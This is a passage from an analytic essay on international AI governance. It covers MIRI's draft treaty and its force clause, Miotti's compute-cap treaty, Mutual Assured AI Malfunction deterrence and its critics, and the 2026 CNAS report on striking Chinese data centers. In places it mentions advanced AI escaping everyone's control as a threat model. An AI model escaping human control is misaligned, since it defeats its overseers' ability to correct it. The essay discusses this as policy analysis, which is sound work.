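Suppose a country outside the treaty has smuggled in 20,000 H100 chips and installed them in one building. Scher and colleagues price sixteen of these chips at about $500,000, which would make the whole stock worth about $625 million. The chips would draw about 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to be able to detect sites with more than 10,000 such chips by their size, electrical equipment and heat, although Epoch AI finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to locate. Suppose American intelligence discovers this one through discrepancies in a distributor's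 sales records.

American officials would first have to decide what their evidence proves. Outsiders are not supposed to own such a cluster, but Article XII permits force only against activities aimed at superintelligence. Possession of the chips is arguably not enough if the owners are only running an existing chatbot for customers, but if they are training a model above the limit, members must presume that they are aiming at superintelligence. The two activities may look much the same from outside the building. In a member country, inspectors could demand entry within 24 hours, and the government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty gives a non-member no such hearing, although the council may ask it for information.

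The United States would then impose sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, and might appeal to the Security Council. Even if the appeal failed, for example because Russia vetoed a resolution, the United States would still have done what the treaty requires.

There might be no time for any of this. At half their peak speed, 20,000 H100s would pass the treaty's limit on a training run in about 28 hours. In five days they would perform slightly more operations than DeepSeek-R1's training is estimated to have taken. Sanctions usually take months or years to have an effect, so nearly any real case would be time-sensitive, and the United States could go straight to force. DeepSeek-R1 has been public since January 2025 without causing a catastrophe, so the exemption for time-sensitive cases would cover runs of a size already known to be survivable. The drafters would reply that a later run of the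 same size might not be survivable if it used better methods.

The choice of measure would depend on what is necessary and proportionate. If a cyberattack would stop the run, bombing the building would not be necessary. MIRI has described the measures as a ladder that starts with sanctions, continues with cyber interdiction, and ends with seizing or disabling hardware. But Article XII lists cyber operations, seizure and military destruction in no stated order. If American officials had good reason to think a cyberattack would fail, they could begin with an airstrike.

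The United States would publish its statement, identify the building, and promise to stop once the chips were destroyed or handed over. It would have to stop after a successful strike, but the text leaves unclear whether it could continue if a copy of the half-trained model survived in another city. The agency would have no right to enter the country, so it could not easily certify that the work had ceased. In practice, the United States would probably make that judgment itself.

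No other member could lawfully punish the United States for a measured strike. But the country it had bombed would have made no promise to refrain and might retaliate, and the article does not oblige other members to defend the United States. If journalists later showed that the building had only been running a chatbot, the fifteen-member council could rule against the United States by majority vote. In the two-member version, the United States could block the ruling.

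### Did MIRI soften the language?

MIRI has published the idea in several forms, and the wording on force varies a good deal.

| Text | How it describes force | Who reviews a strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty published with the book, 2025 | "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware" | Fifteen-member council, by majority |
| Report of November 2025, main text | Means to "disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development" | Not mentioned |
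| Report of November 2025, appendix | The same words as the book's treaty | United States and China, by consensus |
| Summary of May 2026 | "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" | The council in the report's appendix |

In their appendix, Scher and colleagues repeat Article XII almost word for word. Their notes on it are blunter than the article, describing "narrowly targeted airstrikes" once all diplomacy has failed. Similar agreements leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues stated it partly because they thought, as Yudkowsky had argued with his example of Russia, that a plain warning deters better, and partly so that they could add rules against abuse.

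Little of this appears in the main text. Its passage on enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions, then mentions "other means at their disposal" without saying that these include bombs. The version that Scher and colleagues published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference omits the appendices, including Article XII.

The MIRI summary again mentions military force openly, but frames it carefully. It argues that states that understand the danger may attack one another even without a treaty, and that the treaty offers them alternatives. It describes force as for use "in extremis" and says the agreement "acknowledges the right" of states to use it, whereas Article XII "authorizes" them to do so. The summary also makes the rule sound stricter than it is. It says members will refrain from force except in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives, while the article only requires that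 some alternatives come first. MIRI therefore softened the presentation but not the power to strike, and the one large change of substance, the smaller council, made the review weaker.

### A treaty without the clause

A treaty against large training runs need not mention force. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed such a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). It would ban models above a computing limit, for civilian and military use alike. Each government would enforce the ban on its own territory, report where its large concentrations of chips are, and test emergency plans for halting a training run just before or just after it crossed the limit. Members would report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, set up a hotline between their leaders, and settle disputes by negotiation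 or other peaceful means. They would negotiate about an international agency later.

Miotti's treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications, and a member could leave on six months' notice without giving up any chips. These terms make it much easier to join than MIRI's. But its only provision for countries that stay out is whatever action the Security Council might take, which any permanent member could veto. In the case of the country with 20,000 smuggled chips, members could report the building to the Security Council, but the treaty provides no further step if the Council does nothing.

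Which draft looks better depends on how much harm a single violation could do. If the main danger is a race between large countries, a treaty they can accept may remove most of it, even if a few others ignore the limit. If a single forbidden training run could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, a treaty that cannot stop non-signatories only delays the disaster.

### What if some countries stay out?

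The most common objection to any such treaty is that the cautious countries would stop while the reckless ones carried on. Scher and colleagues accept the premise, and estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that someone else would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

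In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI describes further problems. Researchers might move to countries without a ban, and members might secretly send their forbidden work there. Companies outside the treaty could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments against joining. A member that saw an outsider racing ahead and was unsure anyone could stop it might abandon the treaty and join the race. The threat of force therefore has to convince members, as well as outsiders, that somebody would act on it.

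MIRI's answer relies much more on controlling the supply of chips than on airstrikes. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined the treaty, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips that outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere in the world. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing, and poorer members would also get technical help. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that refused to join. They would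 use sabotage and destruction only against projects that these measures failed to stop.

This answer works well for a small country that starts without chips, but less well for one that already has some. MIRI thinks a state short of chips would need many years to make up for the shortage with better algorithms. But if such a state matched the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite for the whole field, its 20,000 chips would do the work of 540,000 after three years. An isolated country with few researchers would presumably improve more slowly, though nobody knows by how much.

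The answer fails if a country with a very large stock of chips stays out, and MIRI itself says that such countries have to join. It proposes offering them economic benefits and, if that is not enough, putting pressure on them through trade. Taiwan is a special problem because most of the world's AI chips come from there and its political status may keep it from signing. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound anyway, as it has done with the NPT, and admit inspectors under a separate arrangement.

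MIRI claims only that a partial treaty would slow unsanctioned projects and make them easier to detect, not that it would remove the danger. It hopes for at least as many members as the NPT, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. By that standard, a treaty that did as well as the NPT would have failed four times, though many people still consider the NPT a success.

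## Threatened sabotage between rivals without a treaty

MIRI's treaty would do little until the United States and China had both signed it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, described a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, and that governments that understand this will not dare to try building it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

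Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. The other two parts of their strategy are keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive. Unlike Yudkowsky and MIRI, they do not want a general halt. States would keep competing in AI but would not try to dominate.

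### Why a rival would not wait

The argument starts from each state's wish to survive. If a country races to superintelligence and loses control of it, it endangers its rivals along with everyone else. If it keeps control, its rivals face a far stronger opponent, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare their position to that of the Aztecs facing the conquistadors. Either outcome threatens a rival, so it doesn't have to guess which will happen. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument for TIME, asked Americans to imagine that Beijing was in the lead.

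In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explained how a lead could grow so large. They expect it to come from an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. They quote Sam Altman's remark about doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

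Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that such a gap would open. Capabilities might keep rising at a pace rivals can follow, as they did from 2022 to 2025, with China about six months behind. A rival might also protect enough of its nuclear weapons to deter a country with better AI. Delaney thinks even speculative AI-powered weapons would probably miss some, possibly dozens of warheads. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the think tank RAND, expects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single step gives one country absolute power.

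Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that a rival could simply steal the model. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax, which is one reason they think sabotage would succeed. But a spy who can corrupt a model can probably also copy it, giving the spy's government its own model. In an unsigned reply under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the rivals. That makes sense if the fear is of domination, but a second copy makes matters worse if the fear is that nobody can control the system.

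The argument also requires that rivals can see a large AI project and damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the size and heat of data centers make them visible. Burying one would take years longer and cost far more, and a buried one would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Jason Ross Arnold argued that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the paper assumes, and that a sudden advance might catch them off guard. Satellite images, for instance, would not show whether AI had taken over the research inside a data center. His guest commentary, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), appeared in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits.

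Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will sabotage rivals' AI projects because they have the motive and the opportunity. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence services already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. Someone is therefore probably preparing attacks on AI projects, though governments prepare for many attacks that they never carry out. The argument is that a government will hold back if it expects rivals to wreck its project before completion, because it would gain nothing by starting.

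Threatened sabotage works only if China expects an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, China is willing to attack, and the United States prefers a compromise to a war. Delaney put about 70% on the first claim. If each of the other two were also 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be about 34%.

### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. It begins with espionage, which lets a state learn what its rival is building without damaging anything. Next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders interfere with a training run to make the model worse. The precedent is the Stuxnet attack on Iran. If that is not enough, a state can openly launch a cyberattack on a data center or its power supply. Kinetic strikes come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues call them "likely unnecessary".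 At the top are wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things its rival values outside AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more reluctant than Yudkowsky about missiles, but they do not rule them out. The milder threats also depend on the harsher ones, since a developer that kept hackers out would otherwise have nothing more to fear. As AI companies get better at protecting their networks, MAIM relies more on the strikes that Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid.

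Such attacks could start a war by accident, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several precautions. Rivals should explain the escalation ladder to each other beforehand, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They should keep large stocks of chips away from regimes too reckless to be deterred, and improve their cyberattacks so they have an alternative to missiles. The paper also recommends inspections and remote sites for data centers, which a later section covers.

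The proposal also calls for states to leave their AI projects vulnerable to one another. Its model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles. These limits reassured both sides, because a country with a good enough shield might have been tempted to attack first and then intercept the few missiles its victim had left.

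Covert sabotage fits poorly with the advice to explain the escalation ladder, because a threat deters only those who know about it. If hackers spoil a training run so discreetly that the engineers blame a software fault, the developer will fix the fault and start again without learning that a foreign government objected. Sabotage obvious enough to serve as a warning can also provoke a response.

### No common rule and no common authority

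MIRI's draft treaty at least ties an attack to published limits and has a council review it afterwards, while MAIM does neither. A state could lose a data center over a project it had never promised to give up, to an attacker working on the same thing. The government that feels threatened decides whether the project is dangerous enough to attack. Neither the victim nor its allies have promised not to retaliate.

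Hendrycks and colleagues distrust agreements that are not backed by such threats. They expect governments to break any treaty that nobody enforces, because armed forces want many of the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid. MIRI also thinks a treaty needs force, and its *Refining MAIM* credits Hendrycks and colleagues' paper with recognizing that states will not "sit idly by" while others develop AI without restriction. But MIRI wants states to agree on a limit first and then enforce it, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect mutual threats to come first and give states a reason to negotiate. They write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. A mature version of MAIM might therefore look much like MIRI's proposal.

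Unlike a treaty, MAIM is also partly a prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the default, meaning that great powers will be in this situation whether or not they adopt it as a policy. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper did not clearly separate what states will do from what they should do. The unsigned reply concedes that the paper could have been clearer and separates the two. It describes large AI projects as exposed to rivals who have reasons to cripple them, and advises states to keep the projects exposed even if technology later makes them easier to disperse or protect. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's center, treats the strategy as advice, since it urges policymakers to carry it out.

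The difference matters most to a country in the lead. If MAIM is a fact, the United States has to accept it. But Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative, in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centers, and hides its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be if the rivals communicated poorly. They also note that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, which American leaders may not want.

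Governments have so far shown few signs of thinking the way the theory predicts. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, found that American officials assumed the United States was ahead and could stay ahead. By most accounts, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought that putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. The theory's prediction is about states that believe a rival is close to superintelligence, so this evidence neither supports nor refutes it.

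### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Under MAD, each side threatens to retaliate if attacked. Each has enough well-protected weapons to destroy the other even after a full attack, so whoever attacks first brings about its own destruction. As long as neither side attacks, neither has to carry out its threat.

Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival had attacked anyone, whereas under MAD it would destroy the rival's cities in retaliation. Mazarr writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers left their cities exposed, which preserved each side's ability to retaliate and so made a first strike pointless. Leaving their data centers exposed would instead preserve each side's ability to strike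 first.

Mazarr's own proposal stays closer to the Cold War model. He suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each keep the ability to retaliate against an attack that uses superintelligence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, likewise calls for a more resilient American AI industry, regardless of who is ahead. The ability to retaliate might reassure a government that fears domination, but it would be useless against an AI that had escaped everyone's control. Mazarr's answer to that danger is better safeguards and a society able to withstand disruption.

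MAIM also threatens a much smaller penalty than MAD. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in the same month as the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a state loses its AI program whether it halts voluntarily or is attacked. If the two losses are about equal, the state may as well continue and risk an attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 10 units and would lose 1 unit, the money it has spent, if a rival wrecked the project. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, the expected value of going ahead is 10(1 − *p*) − *p*. This is positive unless *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%, so sabotage with an 80% chance of success would not deter this government. Now suppose a nuclear attacker would gain 10 units if the attack went unanswered but lose 1,000 if the victim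 retaliated. Attacking is not worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is above about 1%. MAD can therefore deter an attacker who strongly doubts that retaliation will come, while MAIM requires near certainty that sabotage will succeed. The gap would be smaller for a government that feared losing control of its own AI, because it would value success at less than 10.

Wildeford and Delaney do not think this is certain. The owners could rebuild a data center or continue in another one, and training may come to depend less on large central sites, so an attack might only delay the project. If the delay lasted two years and algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the developer would then need about a ninth of the computing power to train the same model. By then, a rival that had been six months behind could be a year and a half ahead. That might satisfy an attacker that had feared domination,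 but the victim would now have the same reason to attack.

Even an attack that was sure to work might be too dangerous to threaten. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings to argue that even vague threats can deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But if such warnings deter attacks on power stations, they might deter attacks on data centers just as well, and MAIM depends on rivals being willing to attack data centers.

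According to Mazarr, the RAND commentary he wrote with colleagues also argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe would need to stop only the most threatening project, which might occupy far fewer sites, though other data centers could take over part of its work. The commentary added that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

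The nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling studied how someone could credibly threaten to do something that would also ruin them. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to light a match on purpose, but each can raise the risk of an accidental fire and hope that the other gives in. Kluth thinks this describes the AI race better than stable deterrence does. A limited attack on a data center could put pressure on a rival in the same way, because nobody would know where it might lead, but the victim's threat to retaliate would put the same pressure on the attacker.

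### The authors' answer

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that critics were judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They described the nuclear parallel as "pedagogical" and said their case rested on the particular features of AI. MAIM relies on threats of pre-emption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, whereas MAD relies on threats of retaliation. The table lists seven features that Wildeford and Delaney think made MAD work, their doubts about each in the case of AI, and the answers from Hendrycks and Khoja or the unsigned replies.

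| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about AI | Answer from MAIM's defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | AI advances gradually, with no comparable moment | Fully automated AI research is one possible red line, and ambiguity can also deter |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Developers may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge them | The largest data centers are conspicuous, and laboratories guard their secrets badly |
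| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack | Fear of sabotage deters a project whoever the saboteur might be |
| The means to retaliate survive a first strike | Nobody knows what an AI-led attack could disable | A state that loses its project can still sabotage someone else's |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild | Slowing a project is also useful |
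| States rarely lose control of their weapons | Advanced AI might escape control | That danger is itself a reason to disrupt a project |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments have accepted MAIM | Security officials already know the stakes, and norms will adapt |

The defenders are right about some of these. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about attribution and surviving forces mostly concern attacks carried out by AI, while MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects. Still, a country might blame the wrong rival for a ruined training run and retaliate against it.

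The comparison with Iran is less convincing because, as in Yudkowsky's example of Osirak, the target had no nuclear weapons. Iran also could not attack American nuclear facilities as the United States attacked Iran's, whereas two great powers could each damage the other's AI projects. Calling the attacks pre-emptive is also doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that fully automated research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, so an attack when that research began would usually be preventive. The vulnerability isn't always mutual either, since Russia, whose AI program Hendrycks and Khoja call weak, could threaten American projects without having a comparable one to lose.

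Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection about costs partly by setting a more modest goal. They say MAIM would be useful even if a determined state went ahead with a project. Threats tied to fully automated research might persuade that state to choose less dangerous methods. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would learn how far it was prepared to go. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay the most destabilizing projects for some years, until states can set up a more reliable system.

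Delay of that kind could be useful, but it is much weaker than a balance in which no state dares to try. MIRI defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching negative consequences to it, and concludes that MAIM does not meet the conditions for deterrence in its current form. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would persist against steadily escalating attacks, and a harsher penalty would indeed deter a government at a lower risk of suffering it. In the example above, if the government's loss rose from 1 unit to 100, it would be deterred once the chance of that loss passed about 9%. But to inflict a loss that large, the rivals would have to escalate to attacking much more than each other's data centers.

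## The 2026 CNAS report and the response in Washington and Beijing

Under MAIM, any great power might sabotage any other. *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security published on 27 August 2026, considers only the United States and China, and advises the United States. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official under President Obama and is now deputy director of the center's Indo-Pacific program. In early September, news sites reported that he wanted the United States to prepare to bomb China's data centers, and some reported that he wanted it to bomb them, without mentioning preparation.

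### A supposed breakthrough in China

According to CNAS, Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and works out how that would change the competition between the United States and China. He does not predict that anyone will build it. Journalists tended to miss this distinction. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and TechRadar both reported that he treats AGI as inevitable.

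The report describes five ways AGI could shift power between the countries: faster economic growth, more influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and knock-on political effects. Loss of control, MIRI's main reason for wanting a ban, is only one of the five, and most of the others concern which country would end up stronger.

Stokes also doubts that China is racing toward AGI. He thinks Beijing gives AGI more priority than it used to, but that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not treat it as a guiding aim and perhaps never will. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that American models are some months ahead. He worries that China might overtake the United States through a "surprise technological breakthrough", perhaps in robotics or other AI that controls machines in the physical world.

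A surprise breakthrough would be hard to stop with a preventive strike. If American intelligence agencies had not seen it coming, they would probably also struggle to find where the work was being done, which might not be in one of the giant data centers that satellites can find. Stokes adds that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment. The stages he distinguishes, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it, could then be hard to tell apart, and officials might not know whether it was already too late for a preventive strike.

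### What Stokes recommended and what he listed

Most of the report's nine recommendations do not involve force. For example, Stokes wants the United States to keep its technology from helping China's AI developers and to open diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. He also wants domestic programs to cushion AGI's effects on society.

Two recommendations are directly relevant to a possible strike. One is to develop a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading models. The other is to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. In such an exercise, officials play through an imaginary crisis to learn which decisions they would face and what they would need to know. Wilkins called it "readiness drills", which sounds more like military practice for an attack. Because the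 exercise would examine when the United States might intervene, participants could conclude that it never should.

Stokes mentions bombing elsewhere in the report, where he reviews diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures and asks the government to consider whether they are feasible. The table separates the measures he recommends from those he lists as options.

| Measure | What Stokes says about it | Status |
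| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of models | The United States needs a technically sophisticated method | Recommendation |
| Scenario exercise | It should test when and how the United States might intervene | Recommendation |
| Stealing or reverse engineering AGI | The United States should prepare to do so if China gets AGI first | Recommendation |
| Sabotage by infiltrators or hackers | A cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation | Option |
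| Bombing data centers | Conventional weapons would be enough, but this is the most dangerous option | Option |

Stokes thinks a cyberattack would be safer partly because governments already accept such attacks, to some extent, as normal practice below the threshold of war. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports this part of his argument in *Съветник на Обама*. Most of the hacking that governments tolerate is spying or fairly limited disruption. A government might react very differently if hackers wrecked a project it thought its future power depended on.

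He warns more plainly that bombing would cross a major threshold that the United States and China have not crossed before. He also wants agencies to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to a general war between the two countries. Dir.bg complains that he does not consider how China would probably respond. This is a serious gap, because whether a strike is worth considering depends mostly on that response. A scenario exercise might help to fill it, if the people playing the Chinese side were competent.

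The passage on sabotage describes what a "laggard state" might do to the AGI systems of "the leading state", without naming either country. Wilkins took the laggard to be the United States. But by the estimate Stokes cites, China is behind today, so the passage could equally describe what Beijing might do to American data centers.

### The event of 3 September

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The remark appears in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha). Stokes compared the task to the way an earlier generation of policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and then worked backwards from the science to its implications for policy.

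Dir.bg points out a weakness in the comparison. Nuclear weapons are physical objects with properties people can observe and measure, whereas AGI is still hypothetical. The first officials to consider nuclear policy knew roughly how much damage a bomb could do to a city, but nobody knows what AGI could do for a country, and Stokes himself says that a state might fail to turn it into wealth or power. That uncertainty counts against a strike, because the United States would accept an immediate risk of war to prevent an advantage that China might never gain.

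Stokes did more than list an attack on China among other possibilities, though he did not urge the United States to carry one out. An agency that has worked out what evidence would justify a strike has removed one obstacle to ordering it. It also has a standard for refusing, which could be valuable if a frightened president wanted to act on a rumor. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how demanding the standard was, and Stokes left that to the agencies.

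### Stopping a rival while continuing

Yudkowsky and MIRI wanted force used to uphold a limit that would also bind the countries doing the bombing. Stokes's proposal includes no such limit, and under it the United States would keep investing in AI before, during and after any intervention.

A country could avoid an attack under MIRI's treaty by keeping its training runs small and letting inspectors check. China could avoid the attack that Stokes describes only by staying behind the United States, and no government is likely to promise that. China would also struggle to prove that it was staying behind, because the point at which a project becomes intolerable would depend on the progress of American projects.

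The value of a strike also depends on which danger is greater. If the main danger is that nobody can control AGI, bombing the Chinese project would leave the same danger in the American one and perhaps gain a little time. That time would help only if American companies used it to make their systems safer, which the plan doesn't require. If the main danger is that the other country will dominate, a strike makes more sense, at least to Washington, but the Chinese government then has the same reason to bomb American data centers. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in doing so to preserve itself, and how anyone would verify that China had AGI.

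The United States would have more to lose than China if both countries adopted this reasoning. Most of the publicly known large data centers are in the United States, and American companies are ahead, so a rule that permits attacks on the leader would currently make the United States the first target.

### How an option became a proposal

Wilkins, TechRadar and Guancha all drew on one report in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, whose headline said that someone had urged the United States to *consider* strikes. Wilkins kept "consider" in the headline but opened the article by saying that Stokes had the idea to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". TechRadar changed the headline to an instruction to bomb and wrote that Stokes suggested escalating rapidly if cyberattacks failed. Stokes had called bombing the final option, describing its place on a list of dangers.

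The headlines about bombing are based on lines about missiles and bombs in the report itself. The summary on CNAS's website does not mention bombing, which shows how small a part the strikes play in Stokes's advice.

An even less reliable version is the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on the report calls strikes a "proposal" and a "recommendation", and adds that critics widely consider the recommendation reckless. The text is labeled as AI-written, and a notice states that it should not be taken as the official view of the OECD or its members. The entry is therefore not evidence that an international body condemned the report.

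The report represents only its authors' views, because CNAS takes no positions as an institution (CNAS, 2025). Its researchers disagree about how to think of the competition. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the day before the event, summarizes a report in which Daniel Remler argues that policymakers should stop thinking in terms of an AI race and instead measure the absolute risks of Chinese systems. On that view, it would matter much less who arrived first. The idea of strikes was also present in Washington before Stokes raised it. In December 2025, a CNAS commentary named military pre-emption as one end of the American debate on AGI and a crash program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, as the other.

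### William Hartung's criticism

William Hartung studies the arms trade and military spending at the Project on Government Oversight, a nonprofit in Washington. The first of his two objections was that strikes on Chinese data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, which could be tragic for everyone involved. Stokes had said much the same, so they differ mainly over whether that risk rules out strikes or only makes them a last resort.

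Hartung's other objection was that the United States would be attacking data centers because of how China "might or might not" use them in the future, which he called "the height of recklessness". A supporter of Stokes could answer that nobody would attack on a guess, because the agencies are supposed to work out beforehand what evidence they would need. But even the best evidence would concern something that had not happened. American officials would have to be confident that the data center was about to produce AGI, that China would turn AGI into a decisive advantage, and that it would use this advantage against the United States. Spies might help with the first, but the other two are political forecasts that a stolen document or satellite image could not settle.

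### The reaction in the Chinese press

Guancha took its headline, which begins "utterly reckless", from this kind of criticism, and its main arguments from Hartung. It added that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but that discussing strikes so openly still poisons the atmosphere. It closed with what it presented as China's consistent position, that people should keep control of military AI and that competition in technology is no reason for war. Chinese officials often speak in this style, but the article doesn't quote any of them, so the wording is Guancha's own.

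*Global Times*, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, used the strongest language. In an editorial, it called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and accused the mainstream American media of looking away. It also noted that Kurt Campbell, one of CNAS's founders, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and expressed concern that ideas from the report could reach the government in the same way. That concern is reasonable, since staff do move between such institutes and the government, but it tells us little about whether the next administration would want this particular idea.

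Two of the editorial's accusations rest on imprecise readings. Stokes spoke of working backwards to "policy implications", meaning what officials can learn from a technology, but the editorial treats this as an admission that he had sought "policy impact" all along. The mistake may come from translation, because the Chinese phrase Guancha used for "policy implications" can also mean "influence on policy". The editorial also accuses the report of suggesting a "preemptive strike", whereas Guancha used the Chinese word for a preventive one. This error happens to favor Stokes, because a preemptive attack is easier to justify than a preventive one.

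A better argument in the editorial is that if a government may attack a data center by calling it a strategic threat, it could use the same reasoning to attack supercomputers, chip factories, power grids and communications hubs. Stokes's report does not set a limit like the one in MIRI's treaty, so Chinese readers cannot tell which of their facilities would be safe.

Global Times is state media, and its editorials often show what the leadership is willing to let people read, but they do not commit the government to anything. Global Times wrote in the editorial that China "will not let this fantasy succeed", but did not say what China would do about a strike or a cyberattack. This is not a red line, because the state itself would have to name an act and a penalty to draw one.

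Some Chinese scholars take a much calmer tone when they write about AI and the United States. CISS, an international security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, grants that no major power wants to fall behind in AI. But it argues that the most serious dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological research, can spread from one country to others, and that no country can manage them alone. It wants AI safety on the agenda whenever American and Chinese leaders meet. Stokes's report also recommends talks with China.

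### Where governments stand

Of the Chinese outlets, Guancha said outright that attacking data centers was not American policy, and Global Times feared only that it might become so. Stokes seems to agree that it is not yet policy, because he asked the agencies to *begin* their assessments. He also said that the United States had not for decades organized its intelligence services to steal technological secrets. When a reporter asked the White House about Yudkowsky's essay in 2023, neither the reporter nor the press secretary mentioned airstrikes.

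American trade policy has gone in nearly the opposite direction. According to CNAS, President Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips, which are more advanced than the H100. CNAS researchers Janet Egan and James Sanders wrote that these sales threaten one of the main American advantages in AI. The sales also conflict with Stokes's advice to keep American technology out of Chinese AI. A government that thought it might soon have to destroy Chinese data centers would probably not help equip them, so Washington seems unlikely to bomb them, at least under this administration and at this stage of the technology.

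Some of Stokes's colleagues also prefer the alternative of refusing to sell. In the same newsletter, Egan and Michelle Nie argue for restricting sales of chipmaking machines, which would limit what China can produce for years rather than what it can buy today. This would work too slowly to be of much use against a sudden breakthrough, the case that worries Stokes. But it carries far less risk of war, and a government could adopt it long before it knew whether AGI was coming.

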